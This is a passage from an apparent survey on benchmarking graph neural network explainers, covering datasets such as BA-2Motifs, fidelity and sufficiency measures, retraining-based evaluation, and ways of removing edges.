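MixMotif, from *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), is designed to bias the model by linking each type of motif to a particular type of base graph, and the researchers can set the strength of that link. They train one GNN on data without the link and another on data with a strong one, then tune the explainers on the first GNN and apply them to the second with the same settings. A good explainer should reveal that the second GNN relies on the base. The exact ground truth is unknown, but the researchers have reason to expect a particular difference between the two models. They would still need to confirm that the second GNN learned the bias, for example by testing its accuracy on graphs without the link.

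The largest repair so far uses real molecules. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, find the ground truth with the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which gives colours to the nodes of a graph:

1. Each atom starts with a colour for its chemical element.
2. In each round, every atom gets a new colour determined by the colours of its neighbours. After three rounds, the colour describes the pattern of atoms up to three steps away.
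3. The researchers look for a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other, and discard the molecules that break the rule. In the remaining data, the colour occurs in every molecule of one class and in none of the other.
4. The atoms within the pattern become the ground truth.

The paper provides 15 datasets made this way, and its method can produce over 2,000 more. Standard GNNs can distinguish only the patterns that this algorithm can, and the most expressive ones can distinguish all of them. A suitable GNN can therefore learn the chosen pattern in principle, though it may learn another one. The paper calls the patterns "proxy" ground truths.

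Ten of the 15 datasets have a pattern for only one class, and the researchers score explanations only for that class. This avoids penalising an explainer when the model treats the other class as the default. But a model could instead detect something typical of the class without a pattern and treat the class with the pattern as the default.

One of the other five datasets, "charlie", seems to contain a default class of this kind. The pattern for its first class takes zero rounds to find, so it is just a type of atom, while the pattern for its second class takes three rounds. The GNN trained on it has only one layer, so no node receives information from more than one step away, and the model cannot have recognised the second pattern as a whole. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was nevertheless 1.000 on the test set. Integrated Gradients had an AUC of 1.000 for the first class and 0.406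 for the second, and no explainer did better than 0.599 on the second. Most likely, the model checks for the atom and assigns every other molecule to the second class. The low scores on that class would then reflect the choice of ground truth more than the quality of the explainers.

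## What tests on the trained model show

Researchers who evaluate explainers on BA-2Motifs assume that an explainer that finds the motif has found what the model used. They can test this on the trained model by removing the edges an explainer ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Such tests do not need a motif mask, so they also work on real data. But they have other problems, and the design of BA-2Motifs makes some of them worse.

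### Necessity and sufficiency

Fidelity is a family of faithfulness measures that remove or keep the explanation and record how the model's output changes. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, separate two aims: explaining why a label is correct, and explaining why a model predicted it. For the second aim, they compare the model's predictions before and after the change:

Deletion fidelity (Fid+) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ 1[f(G without E) = f(G)]

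Sufficiency (Fid−) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ 1[f(E alone) = f(G)]

Here f(G) is the class the model predicts for graph G, E is the explanation, and N is the number of graphs. The bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. A high Fid+ means the explanation is necessary, because predictions change without it. A low Fid− means it is sufficient, because the model makes the same predictions from the explanation alone. Other versions use the true label or the change in the predicted probability.

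Both measures give the model graphs unlike its training data. Every training graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes, 25 or 26 edges and one motif. Removing a house's edges leaves 20 edges, no cycles and four unconnected nodes, while keeping only the house leaves six edges. The prediction may therefore change because the graph differs from the training data rather than because the evidence the model used is missing.

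BA-2Motifs has no class for graphs without a motif, which limits what deleting edges can show. Without the motif's edges, graphs from both classes look the same. Suppose an accurate model labels a share q of these graphs "house". Its prediction then changes for a share 1 − q of the house graphs and a share q of the cycle graphs. If the classes are equal in size, the prediction changes for (1 − q + q) ÷ 2 = 0.5 of all graphs, whatever the value of q.

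The true motif should therefore have a Fid+ of about 0.5 on any accurate model, including one that only counts edges. The three-class variant by Villia and colleagues has no label for graphs without a motif either.

### Retraining after removing the edges

One way to deal with unfamiliar graphs is to train the model on them. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, proposed this procedure:

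1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph for a trained GNN.
2. The researchers remove the top 10% of edges from all training and test graphs.
3. They continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. They repeat this for larger shares, up to 90%.

The GInX score is 1 minus the test accuracy. A high score means the removed edges held information the model could not replace. For comparison, the researchers used three artificial rankings: "Truth" ranks the motif's edges first, "Inverse" ranks them last, and "Random" gives every edge a random score.

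The first check of the procedure used BA-HouseGrid, a dataset designed so that neither motif contains the other, unlike the house and the cycle in BA-2Motifs. Without retraining, accuracy fell even under Inverse, which removes uninformative edges first. With retraining, accuracy did not fall under Inverse, but it dropped sharply under Truth, which removes informative edges first, after 10% of the edges were gone. The drop under Inverse therefore happened because the original model had not been trained on graphs with missing edges.

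On BA-2Motifs, a GIN reached 98.8% accuracy. A GAT reached only 42.8%, so the researchers left it out. The GAT probably failed because it takes an attention-weighted average of neighbours' messages, and all nodes in the dataset have identical features.

The main comparison removed 30% of the edges, enough for the whole motif and about two other edges. Removing the true motif first greatly reduced the retrained model's accuracy, while removing it last did not. This confirms that the motif holds the information about the label, as the construction of the dataset already implied.

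Even this result may depend on the readout. Removing 30% of the edges takes about the same number from a graph of either class, so house graphs can still have one more edge than cycle graphs after both motifs are gone. A model with a sum readout could learn to use that difference. Amara and colleagues avoided this by using a maximum readout.

Removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the true motif. Removing eight edges at random leaves the motif intact in only about 12% of cycle graphs and 8% of house graphs. GNNExplainer and GSAT scored about the same as random removal and removal of the true motif, while gradient methods did worse. The paper lists PGExplainer among the methods no better than random but later describes it as performing well. Because the test barely separates random removal from removal of the true motif, it is weak evidence about which explainers are good.

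Ordinary fidelity, which is measured without retraining, did no better, since Random had the highest score of all on BA-2Motifs. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers cut the explainers' output to ten edges but did not cut the artificial rankings. Random gives nearly every edge some weight, so its "explanation" may have kept most of the graph.

Retraining also means that GInX measures whether the remaining graph contains enough information to predict the label, rather than whether the original model used the removed edges. Suppose the original model recognises houses by their triangle, and an explainer correctly ranks those three edges first. Without them, a house graph has no loop, and a retrained model could learn to recognise houses by the missing loop. Accuracy might then stay high, and the explainer would get a low score for a faithful explanation.

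### Self-explainable GNNs compared with random subgraphs

Self-explainable GNNs often have a motif AUC near 1 on BA-2Motifs, and their design is supposed to make their explanations faithful. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested that faithfulness by comparing each model's explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. Among the models tested were GISST, which learns importance scores for edges and features, and two versions of PIGNN (P and T), which compares parts of the graph with learned examples called prototypes.

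| Model | Accuracy | Fid−, explanation (lower is better) | Fid−, random | Fid+, explanation (higher is better) | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

PIGNN+P classified every graph correctly, but its explanations were less sufficient and less necessary than random subgraphs. Removing the explanation almost never changed the prediction, so the model must have had enough evidence elsewhere in the graph. The explanations of GISST and PIGNN+T were more sufficient than random subgraphs but no more necessary. The researchers excluded a fourth model, ProtGNN, which had an accuracy of only 0.51.

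The true motif should also score about 0.5 on Fid+, so the values near 0.5 do not by themselves show that the explanations are poor. With random subgraphs, PIGNN+P scored exactly 0.50 on both measures with no variation between runs, as would happen if the model assigned every damaged graph to the same class. The comparison with random subgraphs is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

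The study's dataset also differs from the standard one in that its graphs have 30 nodes and each node's features give its number of links and triangles. A single node in a triangle can then identify a house, so the whole motif is even less necessary for classification. The study did not test GSAT or measure motif AUC for the models it tested. It shows that a self-explainable design doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but it doesn't show that motif AUC and faithfulness disagree for the same model.

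### Agreement on three other datasets

The best evidence that the two kinds of score can agree comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They defined the probability of necessity (PN) as the share of predictions that change without the explanation, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the share that the explanation preserves on its own. These equal Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. The harmonic mean combines them:

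F_NS = 2 × PN × PS ÷ (PN + PS)

Tan and colleagues ranked four explainers by F_NS and by F1, which measures overlap with the accepted ground truth. The two rankings were identical on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. When the researchers used the accuracy of the explanations instead of F1, one of the six pairs of explainers changed order on two of the datasets.

The comparison covered only four explainers, but a perfect match on three datasets is unlikely to be a coincidence. One of them, CF², was the paper's own method, which optimises necessity and sufficiency directly and came first on both F_NS and F1 on every dataset. The researchers also chose the molecules so that the presence of one chemical group always matched the label, which makes agreement more likely.

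The result may not carry over to BA-2Motifs, which the study did not include. BA-Shapes has a class for nodes outside any house, so a model can predict that class when the house is removed. BA-2Motifs has no such class, so an explainer that always returns the exact motif would have a PN of about 50%. Its F_NS would be at most about 0.67, even with perfect sufficiency, and an explainer that finds only part of the motif might score higher.

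Agreement on a ranking is also weak evidence about individual explanations. CF² had the best sufficiency on BA-Shapes, but its explanations preserved only 68% of the predictions.

### Why fidelity is disputed

Measures of faithfulness can disagree. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common measures by which changes they make to the graph and how they measure the effect on the output. The paper proves that making different changes can move an explanation's score across the entire possible range, depending on the model and the graph. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report both which changes they made and how they measured the effect.

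An experiment on another dataset with planted motifs gave a milder example. GSAT's explanations ranked first for sufficiency when the test only removed random edges, but second when it also replaced the rest of the graph with another sample's. The top two models were close in both cases, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

The same paper proves that common necessity measures do not penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. If removing a house changes the prediction, removing the house along with ten irrelevant edges will usually change it too, and both explanations get the same score. Motif AUC, by contrast, is lower when an explainer ranks base edges as high as motif edges. Azzolin and colleagues suggest removing a fixed number of edges from every explanation, so the test is less likely to remove an important edge if the explanation also contains irrelevant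 ones. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges, an existing measure rose slightly from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

A third result is about injective GNNs, which always give different representations to inputs they can distinguish. Every edge has some effect on such a model's output, so under the paper's strict definition, the only perfectly faithful explanation of its prediction for a graph is the whole graph. The planted motif would then always be an imperfect explanation, however well the model had learned the task. Useful explanations have to leave out small effects, and researchers have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

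*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several self-explainable GNNs, including GSAT, can be perfectly accurate while giving explanations unrelated to how they make their predictions. This is possible because the part of the model that selects the explanation receives the whole graph, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in the explanation it selects.

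On BA-2Motifs, for example, the selecting part could mark one base edge in every cycle graph and two in every house graph. The classifying part could then classify each graph just by counting the marked edges. Motif AUC would detect this particular code because the marked edges lie outside the motif.

Such explanations also appeared in ordinary training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one self-explainable GNN was 87% accurate but highlighted background pixels. GSAT's explanations on the same data usually included the digit, so the failure is not inevitable. The main experiments did not use BA-2Motifs.

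The paper also shows that developers can train a model to display misleading explanations, even ones that closely match the accepted ground truth, with little loss of accuracy. An explanation can therefore have a high motif AUC and still leave out something the model relied on.

Many fidelity measures failed to reject explanations known to be unfaithful. On a synthetic dataset where the label depends on node colours, Fid− rejected only 12% to 32% of them, and a version of Fid− that removes random edges rejected at most 11%. Results varied by dataset, and some measures rejected nearly all the unfaithful explanations on the digit dataset.

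The researchers' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation and adds back many different parts of the remaining graph. It rejects the explanation if any combination changes the prediction. EST rejected about half of the unfaithful explanations on the colour dataset and nearly all on the digits. But it can reject faithful explanations when the partial graphs differ from the model's training data, and it does not detect irrelevant edges added to a sufficient explanation.

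### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge. A test can delete the edge and let the model recompute everything that depends on the graph's structure, or it can keep the edge and set its message to zero.

Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. If a test deletes two of the edges, the remaining message has a weight of 1. If the test instead sets those two messages to zero, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3, so the node receives a different total.

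A GIN adds up messages without adjusting their weights, so deletion and silencing give the same result. Di Mauro and colleagues prove this, and their measurements agree to within rounding error. A GCN, another standard GNN, scales each message by the number of links at both ends of the edge, so the results can differ.

The researchers trained GCNs with two to five layers on BA-2Motifs, ten times at each depth. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the edges in two ways, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and then tested each ranking both by deleting edges and by silencing them. The score was the area under a curve showing how far the model's output for the predicted class fell as they deleted or silenced up to half of the edges.

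The "interaction" measures whether the comparison between the two rankings depends on the test:

Interaction = (deletion ranking − silencing ranking, tested by deletion) − (deletion ranking − silencing ranking, tested by silencing)

A positive value means the deletion ranking does better, relative to the other ranking, when the test also uses deletion. Zero means its lead or deficit is the same in both tests.

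A test can also remove one direction of a link or both. Removing single directed edges gave an average interaction of −0.263, but the 95% interval, from −0.561 to 0.064, includes zero, so there was no clear interaction. The interaction also varied with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

When the researchers removed both directions of an edge together, the interaction was 0.332, with an interval from 0.177 to 0.488, and each ranking did better in the test that matched it. With single directed edges, the silencing ranking had the higher average score in both tests. The choice of what counts as one edge therefore changed which ranking scored higher on the deletion test.

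The result also depends on which model output is measured. Di Mauro and colleagues tested GNNExplainer's rankings by both deletion and silencing. For the GCNs on BA-2Motifs, silencing gave higher fidelity by 0.363 when they measured the model's raw score for the predicted class, while deletion gave higher fidelity by 0.0285 when they measured that class's probability. The two outputs can give different results because the probability also depends on the raw score of the other class.

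A fidelity score for a GCN therefore depends on the explanation, how edges are removed and which output is measured. Two papers could test the same explainer on the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Studies that use a GIN avoid the difference between deletion and silencing, but they still have to choose an output and decide whether to remove one direction of an edge or both.

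### Evaluation without a ground truth

Some researchers would drop the planted ground truth altogether. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that an explanation should match the model's behaviour even where that differs from what people expect. Their framework has four measures:

- **Stability** is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same input.
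- **Effective compactness** is the number of changes needed to flip the prediction, starting with the most important edge or feature, up to a limit of 100.
- **Pertinence** is the share of steps at which changes in the explainer's order reduce the model's output more than changes in a random order.
- **Time** is how long the explainer takes.

Unlike plain fidelity, pertinence has a built-in comparison with chance. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count as failures. But the edge version still removes edges without retraining, so the model may still be tested on graphs unlike its training data. The tests also used GCNs and attention-based models, for which deletion and silencing can give different results.

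Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on tasks that involve single nodes or edges. They did not test whole-graph classification, so they have no results for BA-2Motifs. They also excluded PGExplainer because it did not meet their selection criteria. In node classification, Integrated Gradients had an edge pertinence of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for GNNExplainer.

This is the reverse of the order in GInX-Eval, where GNNExplainer did better than gradient methods on most datasets. The tasks differ, but retraining probably explains much of the reversal. When Amara and colleagues measured fidelity without retraining, gradient methods also did better than GNNExplainer on most of their datasets.
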